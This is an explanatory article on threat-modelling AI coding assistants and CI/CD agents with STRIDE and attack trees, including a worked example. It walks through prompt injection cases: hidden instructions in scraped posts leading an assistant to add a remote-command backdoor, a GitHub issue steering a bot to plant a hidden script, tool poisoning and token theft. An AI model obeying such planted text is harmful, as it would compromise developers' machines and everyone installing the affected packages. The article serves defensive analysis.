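# STRIDE and attack trees applied to AI coding assistants: analysing malicious code injection and privilege escalation

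## What an AI coding assistant can touch, and what threat analysis asks

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write or change program code in an editor, a terminal or the automated jobs that build software. Many are also coding agents, which run commands, edit files and call other services. Threat modelling means describing a system in a structured way, working out what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. Two established methods are STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of security threat, and the attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. Security engineers now apply both to coding assistants, mainly because an outsider might use an assistant to get malicious code into a project or to gain rights that nobody granted. Software projects depend on one another's packages, forming a software supply chain, so a single compromised project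 can pass the damage on to everyone who installs it.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these tools into three generations. Code completion tools (2020 to 2022) suggested the next few lines of code. Chat assistants (2022 to 2024) answered questions and wrote longer passages. The agents that followed can access files, a command shell and the web.

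Coding agents are now in common use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used them at work at least weekly in May–July 2026 and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it reweighted the sample to correct for familiarity with its products, among other things. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts daily use at 73%, but only among people who already use coding assistants or agents. Its respondents are also self-selected rather than randomly sampled, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes.

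### One request in an editor

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* traces what happens when a developer with a project open in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, asks the agent what a GitHub issue is about. GitHub is a site that hosts code. An issue is a bug report or a request, and strangers can usually post one on a public project.

The editor sends the question to the model as part of a much longer text, called the context. It assembles this text from the seven sources that VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists, and adds a description of every tool the agent may call. A security analysis mainly needs to establish who can write to each part.

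| Part of the context | Typical content | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Built-in guidelines for the agent | The vendor |
| Customisations | Instruction files, skills, custom agents | The developer, and anyone whose files the project contains |
| User message | The current request | The developer |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages and tool results | Everyone who wrote to the earlier context |
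| Implicit context | The open file or selected text | The author of that file |
| Explicit references | Files and web pages the developer attaches | The author of the file or page |
| Tool outputs | Search results, command output, fetched issues | Whoever wrote the material |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does and how to call it | The tool's publisher |

In normal use, only the system instructions and the user message lie wholly beyond an outsider's reach.

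AI coding assistants get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program, on the developer's machine or elsewhere, that can offer resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions the agent can execute). A project can include its own MCP configuration. Once the developer marks the project as trusted, VS Code can start the servers listed there without asking again.

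The model replies with text, which in the example is a structured request to call the tool that fetches the issue. The program around the model, called the harness, makes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. For larger jobs, VS Code's *Understand AI agents* describes the agent editing code, running tests and fixing errors over many rounds. The model can change files and run commands only through the harness, which usually has the rights of the developer who started it.

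Those rights are broad. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that the company's agents, when run locally, have no container around them and can access system resources directly. A developer's machine often holds keys for logging in to other machines, tokens for the code host and settings for cloud services. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, note that developers need elevated privileges for their work, so a compromised assistant could move from the laptop to production systems.

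Editors restrict AI coding assistants with approvals and sandboxes. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, approval settings determine whether an action may run without asking the developer, while a sandbox controls which files and network addresses a running process can reach. Saved approvals and automatic rules still let some actions run without a prompt. The sandbox restricts terminal commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it allows outbound network traffic by default.

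### An agent in a CI/CD job

A CI/CD pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test, build and release software when its code changes. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for such jobs, a file in the repository (the project's store of code and its history) lists the events that start a job, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed code change). The job runs on a runner, usually a virtual machine that exists only for that job.

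A project might use an agent to sort incoming bug reports. When a stranger posts an issue, a workflow starts and inserts the issue's title and body into a prompt next to the maintainers' instructions. The model returns a tool call, and the agent then reads files, adds a label or posts a comment. In more permissive set-ups it can also change files and open a pull request. The loop is the same as in the editor, except that nobody is there to approve each step.

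The runner may also hold secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a service. Microsoft (2026) lists the repository's own access token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for third-party services, including the key to which model use is billed. GitHub's token is short-lived, but pipelines often use long-lived credentials for outside services, according to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation. The publishing token matters most for the supply chain because its holder can release a new version of a package under the project's name.

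How easily an agent could access these secrets depends on how well the job isolates its parts from one another, and by default it isolates them very little. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) states that everything in an Actions job runs in one trust domain, with sensitive tokens in environment variables and configuration files that all processes on the machine can see. The agent may therefore be able to access a token that the job holds for some other purpose.

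A job's access also depends on the event that triggers it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that when an outsider proposes code from a fork (a personal copy of the project), the standard pull request trigger gives the job read-only rights and no secrets. Jobs triggered by an issue or a comment can have both secrets and a token with write permission. So can jobs started by a variant of the pull request trigger, and GitHub warns maintainers not to run untrusted code under that variant with such access. An issue contains only text, so this arrangement made sense when hostile code was the main worry. Once an agent processes the issue, however, the text alone may be enough for an attack.

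Maintainers can configure an agent far more tightly than this. Only people with write access to a repository can start the Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. It can push to only one branch (a separate line of development), and a human must review and merge its changes.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

Conventional software can be built to keep commands and data apart. A well-written database query puts a customer's name in a slot that the database never executes, whatever the name contains. A prompt has no such slot for data. VS Code labels each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but GitHub explains that the service behind the model merges all the messages into one text before the model processes it, so the labels become part of that text. Training makes the model more likely to respect the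 labels but does not guarantee that it will.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes direct injection, which someone types into the assistant, from indirect injection, which an attacker plants in a web page, document or other source that the model later processes for its task. Indirect injection is the greater concern for coding assistants because the attacker needs no access to the developer's machine or conversation. An attacker who publishes an MCP server can put the text in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. The text can also be hidden from people. Microsoft found injection attempts in GitHub issues inside HTML comments, which a browser hides but the model receives in full.

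In tests from May 2025, GitHub could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 through tool output, but the models often ignored a plain malicious instruction, so the attacker had to word it more carefully. Newer models have replaced all three. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this training reduces these attacks but does not eliminate them. According to the VS Code security guide, instructions guide the model, but "they aren't an enforcement boundary".

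### Code injection, privilege escalation and the confused deputy

Malicious code injection means that an attacker's code enters a project, a build or a developer's machine. An assistant can cause this in three ways, and each requires a different safeguard.

An AI coding assistant may suggest harmful code. In a simulation by Unit 42, a developer attached a file of scraped social media posts and asked the assistant to write a program to analyse them. One post contained hidden instructions. The assistant returned a working analysis program with an extra function, presented as a way to fetch additional data, that would collect a command from the attacker's server and execute it. The attacker did not need to know which programming language the developer used, because the hidden instructions let the assistant decide where the backdoor would fit naturally. The backdoor does nothing until the developer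 runs the code, so careful reading can still stop it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, but a backdoor that looks like part of the requested program is designed to pass an easy check.

An agent may also commit harmful code, recording it in the project's history. Microsoft describes a workflow on a copy of a large open-source documentation project that let a bot search files, read them and open pull requests in response to any new issue. Someone posted an issue disguised as a feature request, and the bot followed its instructions to add a hidden element to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automatic rule had merged the change, the page would have run the attacker's script in readers' browsers. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test payloads. The review before merging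 is the last safeguard in this case, and if it fails, the harm reaches people who never used the assistant.

The third possibility is that the agent runs the attacker's commands on the host, whether that is a laptop or a runner. No code has to enter the project, so a reviewer who inspects the changed files may find nothing. The commands also take effect immediately, and stopping the agent does not undo a command that has finished or recall data that has left the machine. Only requiring approval beforehand or limiting what the process can reach helps against this.

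Privilege escalation, which STRIDE lists as "elevation of privilege", means gaining rights one was not granted. Maloyan and Namiot include the case where an attacker extends their access from one system to other services. The documentation bot allowed escalation because it could prepare and submit the change, so the person who posted the issue did not need write access to the repository. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The attacker steals no password and changes no permission settings, and each access check passes because the request does come from the bot.

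The confused deputy links code injection and privilege escalation, and either can come first. An outsider's text may steer an agent that has write access, which gives the outsider the agent's rights and lets them plant code. Or an injected command may run in a build job and read the publishing token, giving the attacker a right that can outlast the job. An analyst therefore needs to list both the agent's permissions and everyone whose text can reach it. An agent with modest rights that processes public issues in the same environment as a publishing token may well be more dangerous than a powerful one that receives text only from its owner.

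### The four questions

Practitioners usually organise threat modelling around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough?

For the bot that sorts bug reports, analysts answer "what are we building" with a drawing, normally a data flow diagram. It shows the stranger who posts the issue, the job, the model provider, the repository and the stored secrets, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Analysts then add trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. A product's existing boundaries are a poor guide to where these lines belong. In VS Code, users decide whether to trust workspaces, extension publishers, MCP servers and network destinations, but those decisions only control whether something may start or connect, not whether its output is safe.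 A trusted server's output enters the same context as the developer's request, so the analyst has to draw a boundary there that the software does not enforce.

STRIDE and attack trees help identify what can go wrong. The maintainers then decide how to respond. They might take the publishing token out of the bot's job, let only people with write access start it, or accept a risk they consider small. To check whether they have done enough, they compare their diagram of the system with the system as it runs and attack their own safeguards. With coding agents, this check goes out of date quickly because a developer changes the system by connecting one more MCP server.

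## How STRIDE and attack trees work

A STRIDE analysis of what can go wrong starts from the parts of the system, while an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal.

### The six kinds of threat

STRIDE began as an internal Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products*, in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team to look for six kinds of threat at the design stage. The memo appeared in a company journal and stayed out of public view for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*. Microsoft adopted the method in 2002, according to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

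The memo defines a threat as any potential event that would harm the system, a vulnerability as a weakness that makes the event possible, and an attack as what an intruder does to exploit the weakness. For the bot that sorts bug reports, the threat is that a stranger changes the project's code. The vulnerability is that the bot has write access while it processes strangers' issues, and the attack is posting an issue that gets the bot to make the change. Because STRIDE is about threats, a team can use it before writing any code.

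Each STRIDE category corresponds to the failure of one security property. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues) matches the categories to the properties, and *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) gives the short definitions that Microsoft used to teach its developers. The last column of the table below applies these definitions to coding assistants.

| Category | Property violated | Definition | Example with a coding assistant |
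|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A hostile MCP server poses as a well-known one |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An outsider alters an instruction file that the agent loads |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | Nobody can establish whether the developer or the agent made a change |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | The agent sends a key to an outside address |
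| Denial of service | Availability | Blocking or degrading a service | A flood of issues uses up the project's model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | Someone who may only post issues gets the agent to change code |

STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that they are not a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains extra rights can use them to tamper with data. Malicious code injection falls under at least two categories. Adding malicious code to a project is tampering, while Kohnfelder and Garg list running untrusted data as code in a trusted process under elevation of privilege. The overlap does little harm in practice, because the categories mainly help the team find suitable defences, and the team can consider the defences for both when a threat fits two.

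Elevation of privilege applies to AI coding assistants, although Kohnfelder and Garg's memo considered it "not applicable" to desktop applications because the operating system decides which users have which rights. They acknowledged that an application could open the way to attacks on the operating system, and gave Office macros as an example. A code editor is a desktop application, but its agent runs commands with the developer's rights and can take instructions from a stranger's text. The memo's account of servers fits this case better. It describes a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is the confused deputy problem.

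### From a diagram to a list of threats

A data flow diagram has four kinds of elements. An external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a person or another company's service. A process is running code, a data store holds data at rest, and a data flow carries data from one element to another. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries.

Hernan and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented company that collects sales files from its staff and analyses them every week. In their first diagram, the results go into a database that nobody reads. They treat this as a sign that something is missing, since every data store needs both a writer and a reader. They also redraw the salespeople's computers as external entities, because an attacker need not use the company's software or follow its protocols. The rule about readers is also useful for coding assistants, because a team may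 remember that the agent saves notes to a file but forget that a later session loads the file into its context.

After finishing the diagram, the analyst goes through it element by element and considers the threats listed for each element's type in a standard chart. Microsoft called this procedure STRIDE per element.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | |
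| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Data store | | X | Logs only | X | X | |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | |

Hernan and colleagues did not assign repudiation to data stores. It was added later, and Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) explains why. Logs, which are data stores, are almost always the defence against repudiation, so someone who wants to deny an action has a motive to attack the log.

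The chart came from experience with Microsoft's products. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains that teams had relied on brainstorming, which gave incomplete results that others could not easily repeat. Two colleagues then analysed the company's security flaws and found that particular threats clustered around particular types of element. They never published the analysis. Shostack does not claim that the chart applies everywhere, and says it focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates.

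This limitation matters when an analyst has to place a language model in the diagram. A model hosted by another company is outside the team's control, which makes it an external entity, and the chart lists only two threats for external entities, spoofing and repudiation. If the analyst draws the model as a process, all six threats apply, including elevation of privilege, where an outsider gains rights through the model. Drawing it as a process is safer for a coding agent, even though the team does not run the model.

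The chart also shows how much work a diagram will create. Each external entity adds two questions, each process six, and each data flow or data store three, or four if the store is a log. If the drawing of the bug-sorting bot has two external entities (the stranger and the model provider), one process, two ordinary data stores and six data flows, the analyst has 34 questions to answer. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, so the largest would have produced at least 300 questions. Many of the answers will be trivial, and a team can run out of patience before it reaches the important ones.

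In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines each combination of a source, a data flow and a destination, such as the stranger, the issue text and the bot's job. The job also appears in other combinations, such as the one with the store of secrets and the token it supplies. In STRIDE per element, the analyst considers elevation of privilege for the job once and has to remember everyone whose text reaches it. Considering the sender in each interaction helps to reveal a confused deputy, but the analyst has to consider a process again for every interaction it takes part in.

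Neither procedure follows an attack across the whole system. A stranger's text may reach the job in one interaction, the token may reach it in another, and a malicious package may leave in a third. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that parts which are safe on their own remain safe when combined, and that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together. Attaching an agent to an existing build pipeline joins systems in this way.

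### Schneier's safe

An attack tree connects such steps. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, is usually credited with the method, although engineers had long used similar fault trees to study accidental failures. Schneier filed a patent application on attack trees in December 1996 and brought them to a wide audience with a magazine article three years later. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explains the idea with a burglar who wants to open a safe. Part of the tree looks like this:

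- **Open the safe** (any one of these)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (any one of these)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (any one of these)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (both of these)
        - Listen to the conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it is easy to open later

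Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must listen and the owner must say the combination. The other branching points are OR nodes. The steps at the ends, such as picking the lock, are leaves.

The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any child is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's example values, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. If the values are costs in dollars, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs.

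Schneier then looks for the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, which is a $20,000 bribe. The safe's owner could raise the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a successful bribe would cost $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar could hire thugs to make threats instead. Spending more on the same defence would achieve nothing further, because the threats would still cost $60,000.

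The result also depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept expensive attacks and the risk of prison, while bored graduate students will usually avoid bribery and blackmail. An analyst can remove the branches a given attacker would not use and recalculate. Trees can also be reused. A finished tree for opening a safe can become one branch of a larger tree for reading someone's messages. Similarly, a tree for stealing a publishing token could serve any project whose pipeline stores one.

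### What a tree means

Two analysts may draw differently shaped trees for the same system. *Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, defines an attack as a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all its attacks. Two trees therefore agree if they have the same set of attacks. The branches between the goal and the leaves help people organise their thinking but do not change the meaning.

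The set can be built from the bottom:

- A leaf gives one attack, consisting of that leaf.
- An OR node gives every attack that any of its children gives.
- An AND node gives every combination of one attack from each child.

One example is an attack tree for getting a free lunch. In one branch, the attacker orders a meal and leaves without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running, which gives two attacks, "order, window" and "order, run". The whole tree gives six attacks. Two trees are equivalent if they give the same set of attacks, and two rewriting rules are enough to turn one into the other.

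The definition also determines when an analyst can calculate from the leaves of the tree up without first listing every attack, which matters because the list can grow exponentially. Mauw and Oostdijk require the AND operation to distribute over the OR operation. Least cost meets this condition because adding *a* to the smaller of *b* and *c* gives the same result as taking the smaller of *a + b* and *a + c*.

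Working up the tree and listing the attacks can give different costs for defending against every attack. To stop one attack, a defender need only block its cheapest step, so the AND operation is the minimum. To stop all attacks, the defender adds up the costs, so the OR operation is the sum. Suppose a goal requires step *x* and either *y* or *z*, where blocking *x* costs 3 and blocking *y* or *z* costs 2 each. Working up the tree gives the smaller of 3 and 2 + 2, which is 3. Listing the attacks *xy* and *xz* and adding the cost of the cheapest block in each gives 2 + 2, or 4. The second method counts a separate block for each attack, even though blocking *x* stops both. A team choosing safeguards for a coding agent should therefore look for steps that several attacks share before adding up costs attack by attack.

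### Calculating cost and probability

The rules depend on the question:

| Question | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Minimum | Sum |
| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | Minimum | Maximum |
| How long does the fastest attack take, one step at a time? | Minimum | Sum |
| How long does it take if steps can run in parallel? | Minimum | Maximum |
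| How likely is the best single attack to succeed? | Maximum | Product |
| How likely is it that any attack succeeds, if the attacker tries everything? | 1 − ∏(1 − p) | Product |

Here *p* is each child's probability of success, and ∏ means the product over all the children. The formula in the last row holds because an OR node fails only if all its children fail. Each child fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability ∏(1 − p), and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − ∏(1 − p).

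The last two rows can give noticeably different results. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses a small tree for obtaining someone's PIN. The attacker can steal a notebook, which succeeds with probability 0.07, or carry out a two-step cryptographic attack, which succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The best single attack is therefore the theft, at 0.07. An attacker who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − (0.93 × 0.9905), or about 0.079. The second figure suits an attacker who can repeat attempts with little effort, as someone posting issues on a public project often can.

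All the products assume that the steps are independent. This is a strong assumption for coding agents, because one model may handle several steps. If injected text gets the model to open a file, the same text may well get it to send the contents somewhere.

### When one leaf serves several branches

The rules also fail when the same leaf appears in more than one place. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with three leaves, *a*, *b* and *c*, which cost 3, 2 and 4. To reach the goal, the attacker must do either *a* or *b*, and also either *b* or *c*. Working upwards, the analyst picks *b* for each part and gets 2 + 2 = 4. But the attacker needs to do *b* only once, so the minimum cost is actually 2.

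The rules can also give wrong probabilities, and the tree's shape determines whether they are too high or too low. If each leaf has a probability of 0.5, each part of the tree above has a probability of 0.75, and the rules give 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, for the goal. This understates the danger. The attacker reaches the goal if *b* succeeds and otherwise needs both *a* and *c*, so the correct probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63. If the attacker instead needs either *a* and *b* together or *b* and *c* together, the rules overstate the danger, giving about 0.44 when the correct figure is about 0.38.

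Splitting the problem on the shared leaf solves this. If the attacker does *b*, the goal costs 2. If not, the attacker must do both *a* and *c*, which costs 7. The answer is the smaller figure, 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues apply this to every leaf with a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node represents the choice of whether to perform a given step. Their algorithm visits each node once. The graph can become exponentially large in the worst case, but it is often compact in practice, and the analyst can process self-contained parts of the tree separately.

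They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared parts is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. A few questions avoid this difficulty, such as how little skill an attacker needs to succeed. An attacker skilled enough to do *b* once is skilled enough to do it twice, so counting the leaf again doesn't change the answer.

A repeated leaf can also stand for several separate actions. Mauw and Oostdijk let a shared node mean that the attacker performs the step more than once, which makes 4 the right answer in the example above. With coding agents, one planted instruction may serve two branches of an attack, but a developer may have to approve each command separately. The analyst should therefore note at each repeated leaf whether one success is enough. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense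 trees with repeated labels*, address the same problem for trees that include defences.

### Order, defences and who chooses

An ordinary AND node does not specify the order of its steps. In *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) add a node called SAND, whose children must succeed from left to right. In their example, an attacker wants administrator rights on a file server. One route is to gain an ordinary user's rights and then exploit a flaw on the machine to raise those rights. These steps work only in that order. Another route is to exploit flaws in two pieces of login software, in either order. Jhawar and colleagues represent each attack as a graph instead of a collection of leaves, so that the tree's meaning includes the order.

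Attacks on coding agents usually need SAND (sequential AND) nodes because their steps must happen in order. An outsider's text must enter the context before the agent can act on it, and the agent must obtain a publishing token before anyone can misuse it. Order doesn't change the total cost of an attack, but it affects how long the attack takes and how likely each step is to succeed given the ones before it. Defenders can also use the order to see where a late safeguard can still help.

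Attack–defence trees include the defender's moves. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) describes how analysts can use them to ask what an attack costs and how long it takes to detect. In a tree for a coding agent, an approval prompt might counter the step "agent runs a command". The attacker could counter the prompt by choosing a command that the developer has already approved to run automatically. Including both moves shows that the prompt protects against only some commands.

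The least-cost rule also assumes that the attacker chooses the branch at every OR node. Horne, Mauw and Tiu point out in *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative* that the environment or an active defender sometimes chooses instead. For example, an attacker who plants text in a public issue may not know which model will process it. If the text must work on whichever model the project uses, the cost of fooling the weakest model underestimates the cost of the attack.

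### Using the two methods together

STRIDE gives breadth because the analyst uses the chart to examine every element, including those nobody had worried about. An attack tree adds depth and order by showing how separate threats combine to reach a goal. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, recommends STRIDE both to find nodes and to check a finished tree for gaps.

For the bug-sorting bot, an analyst might choose "publish a malicious release" as the root. The STRIDE list supplies candidate leaves: tampering with the text that reaches the agent, elevation of privilege in the job, and disclosure of the publishing token. The analyst puts these under a SAND node and then looks for alternatives, such as spoofing a maintainer to approve the release. Threats that do not lead to this root, such as using up the model budget, go into another tree or stay on the list. If a step in the tree is missing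 from the STRIDE list, the diagram probably lacks an element or a flow.

Drawing a good tree takes skill. Shostack describes a team that collected a very large set of threats to American elections from published work, brainstorming and its own research. The team tried and failed to arrange the threats into trees in a group session, and individuals then did it instead. He advises leaving the arrangement to one person or a very close-knit team.

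Analysts can also start from existing trees. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides 15, arranged by STRIDE category and element type. One covers spoofing a process, for example, and another covers tampering with a data flow, while a single tree covers repudiation by both external entities and processes. The root of each tree is the threat, and the branches are ways to carry it out. To spoof a client, an attacker may obtain existing credentials, abuse password recovery, imitate a login screen or exploit weak authentication. Accompanying tables suggest defences that a system's developers and operators can use. An analyst who reaches a cell in the STRIDE chart can turn to the matching tree for more specific questions.

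These trees are shallower than a tree for a complete attack. Nearly all their nodes are OR nodes, and Shostack deliberately leaves out what an attacker could do next, since administrator rights alone would lead to almost every other tree. An analyst has to add the AND and SAND nodes that connect one threat to another. The trees date from 2014, before the term "prompt injection" was coined. *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* lists a chapter on threats to large language models in the book's second edition, due in January 2027.

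### What the methods leave to the analyst

Neither method can show that an analysis is complete. Each of Shostack's trees ends in a leaf called "other", which makes the tree complete only in a technical sense. He points out that someone drawing a tree for a safe may never think of freezing the metal with liquid nitrogen and hitting it with a hammer. Missing a root is worse, because the analysis then omits a whole group of attacks. Hernan and colleagues add that there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model.

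The largest gap in attack trees is the lack of reliable values for their leaves. Schneier presumes that these values come from painstaking research and expects them to change over time. Shostack wrote in 2014 that the security community knew relatively little about which threats occur in practice. Coding agents make the values harder to estimate because the chance that injected text succeeds can change with the model, the wording and the harness. A success rate measured on one product may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

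Microsoft once tried to fill part of this gap with DREAD, a scheme for ranking threats that a timeline by Shostack (2008) places in 2002. The analyst scores a threat from 1 to 10 on each of five points and adds up the scores:

- **Damage:** how much harm would it do?
- **Reproducibility:** how reliably does the attack work?
- **Exploitability:** how easy is it to carry out?
- **Affected users:** how many people would it harm?
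- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find the weakness?

In his paper on Microsoft's experience, Shostack objects that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation. One analyst can score a threat's damage as 4 and another as 8, with no rule for deciding who is right. Adding the scores also hides important differences. A threat that scores 10, 1, 1, 10 and 3 gets the same total, 25, as one that scores 5 on everything, although the first would be a catastrophe and the second a moderate nuisance. Including discoverability is also questionable, because it lowers the rating of a serious flaw just because the flaw is obscure.

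DREAD totals do not work as leaf values either. A total is neither a cost nor a probability, so adding or multiplying totals in a tree produces a meaningless number.

An analyst without reliable values can still learn from the tree's structure. If one leaf appears in every attack, blocking it stops them all. Rough ranges can also help. If the same route is cheapest across all plausible values, the team can act on it without exact figures. If the ranking changes within a leaf's range, the analyst knows to measure that leaf.

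## A worked analysis of one assistant in the editor and the pipeline

Suppose a small open-source project publishes a package that many other programs install. Its maintainer works with a coding agent in an editor. A CI/CD pipeline on the code host uses a second agent to sort new issues and publishes a release whenever the maintainer merges a change. The project and all the probabilities in its attack tree are fictional. The probabilities illustrate how the calculation works and which guesses matter most, but they are not estimates of the risk of any real product.

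### The diagram and its 67 candidate threats

The diagram's two external entities are the developer and an outside contributor who may post issues and pull requests. Its four processes are the editor agent, the model service, an MCP server that fetches issues, and the pipeline job with its agent. Its three data stores are the repository, the secret store, and the package registry. The model service counts as a process, although another company runs it.

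Ten data flows connect these parts. A two-way exchange counts as one flow.

| Data flow | What it carries | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ↔ editor agent | Requests and approvals; answers and proposed changes | None |
| Editor agent ↔ model service | Context; tool calls | Host |
| Editor agent ↔ MCP server | Tool calls; tool descriptions and fetched issues | Context |
| Editor agent ↔ repository | File contents; changes | Context |
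| Outside contributor → repository | Issues and pull requests | None |
| Repository → MCP server | Issue text | None |
| Repository ↔ pipeline job | Code and issue text; labels, comments and changes | Context |
| Pipeline job ↔ model service | Context; tool calls | Host |
| Secret store → pipeline job | The publishing token | Release |
| Pipeline job ↔ package registry | Releases; packages that the build needs | Release |

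The STRIDE-per-element chart gives 67 candidate threats: 4 for the external entities, 24 for the processes, 9 for the stores and 30 for the flows. An analyst who treats the repository's commit history as a log would add repudiation for that store and get 68. Some candidates need little thought. For example, the code host already checks the outside contributor's identity, so the team can rely on its login to deal with spoofing there.

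Real systems are often larger. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a small company's system for turning customers' emails into market reports. It had 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, so the chart would give at least 166 candidates. They examined only the four processes that involved generative AI and the 11 flows into and out of them, which would reduce the count to 57.

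The same shortcut would leave 42 candidates in the example, covering the two agents, the model service and the eight flows that touch them. But the analyst would then skip the MCP server and the outside contributor, which are the sources of hostile text.

### Threats at the three trust boundaries

The chart treats every process alike, so the analyst uses trust boundaries to decide where to look first. At the context boundary, outsiders' text joins the material the model processes. At the host boundary, a tool call becomes an action on the developer's laptop or the pipeline's runner. The release boundary separates the pipeline job from the publishing token and the package registry.

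Many teams would also draw a boundary between the outside contributor and the repository. That boundary matters less here, because the code host deliberately lets strangers post issues, and the text of an issue cannot influence an agent until the agent loads it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, ask three questions at each boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. For the example, the answers are:

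| Boundary | What crosses it | What can follow | What stands in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Issue text, files, tool descriptions | The model chooses a harmful action | Message labels and the model's training |
| Host | A tool call | A command runs or a file changes | Approval settings and the sandbox |
| Release | A finished build or a publishing command | A new version reaches users | The job's permissions |

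The last column already suggests putting the strongest safeguards at the host and release boundaries, where software can enforce them.

The analyst then works through the six STRIDE categories at each boundary:

| Threat | Context boundary | Host boundary | Release boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An issue poses as a note from the maintainers | A hostile tool uses the name of an approved one | Someone with a stolen token publishes as the project |
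| Tampering | Issue text changes what the agent does | The agent alters source code or its own settings | The published package differs from the reviewed code |
| Repudiation | The author deletes the issue after the agent has processed it | The log attributes the agent's command to the developer | The registry records the token but not the issue behind the release |
| Information disclosure | Issue text gets the agent to quote a private file | The agent sends keys from the laptop to an outside address | The job prints the publishing token in a public log |
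| Denial of service | A flood of issues uses up the model budget | A command deletes the developer's work | Someone withdraws a version that other projects need |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone who may only post issues steers an agent with write access | An outsider's command runs with the developer's rights | Someone without publishing rights gets a release out |

The table lists prompt injection as both tampering with the context and elevation of privilege. Analysts disagree about where it belongs. Zhang and colleagues put it under tampering, while *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but reinterprets them. Elevation of privilege, for example, includes getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

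Listing prompt injection under both tampering and elevation of privilege is more useful here than giving it a separate category. The tampering entry suggests keeping hostile text out of the context, and the elevation entry suggests limiting what the agent may do. A separate category makes prompt injection harder to forget, but "attacks on agents" doesn't identify a security property to defend.

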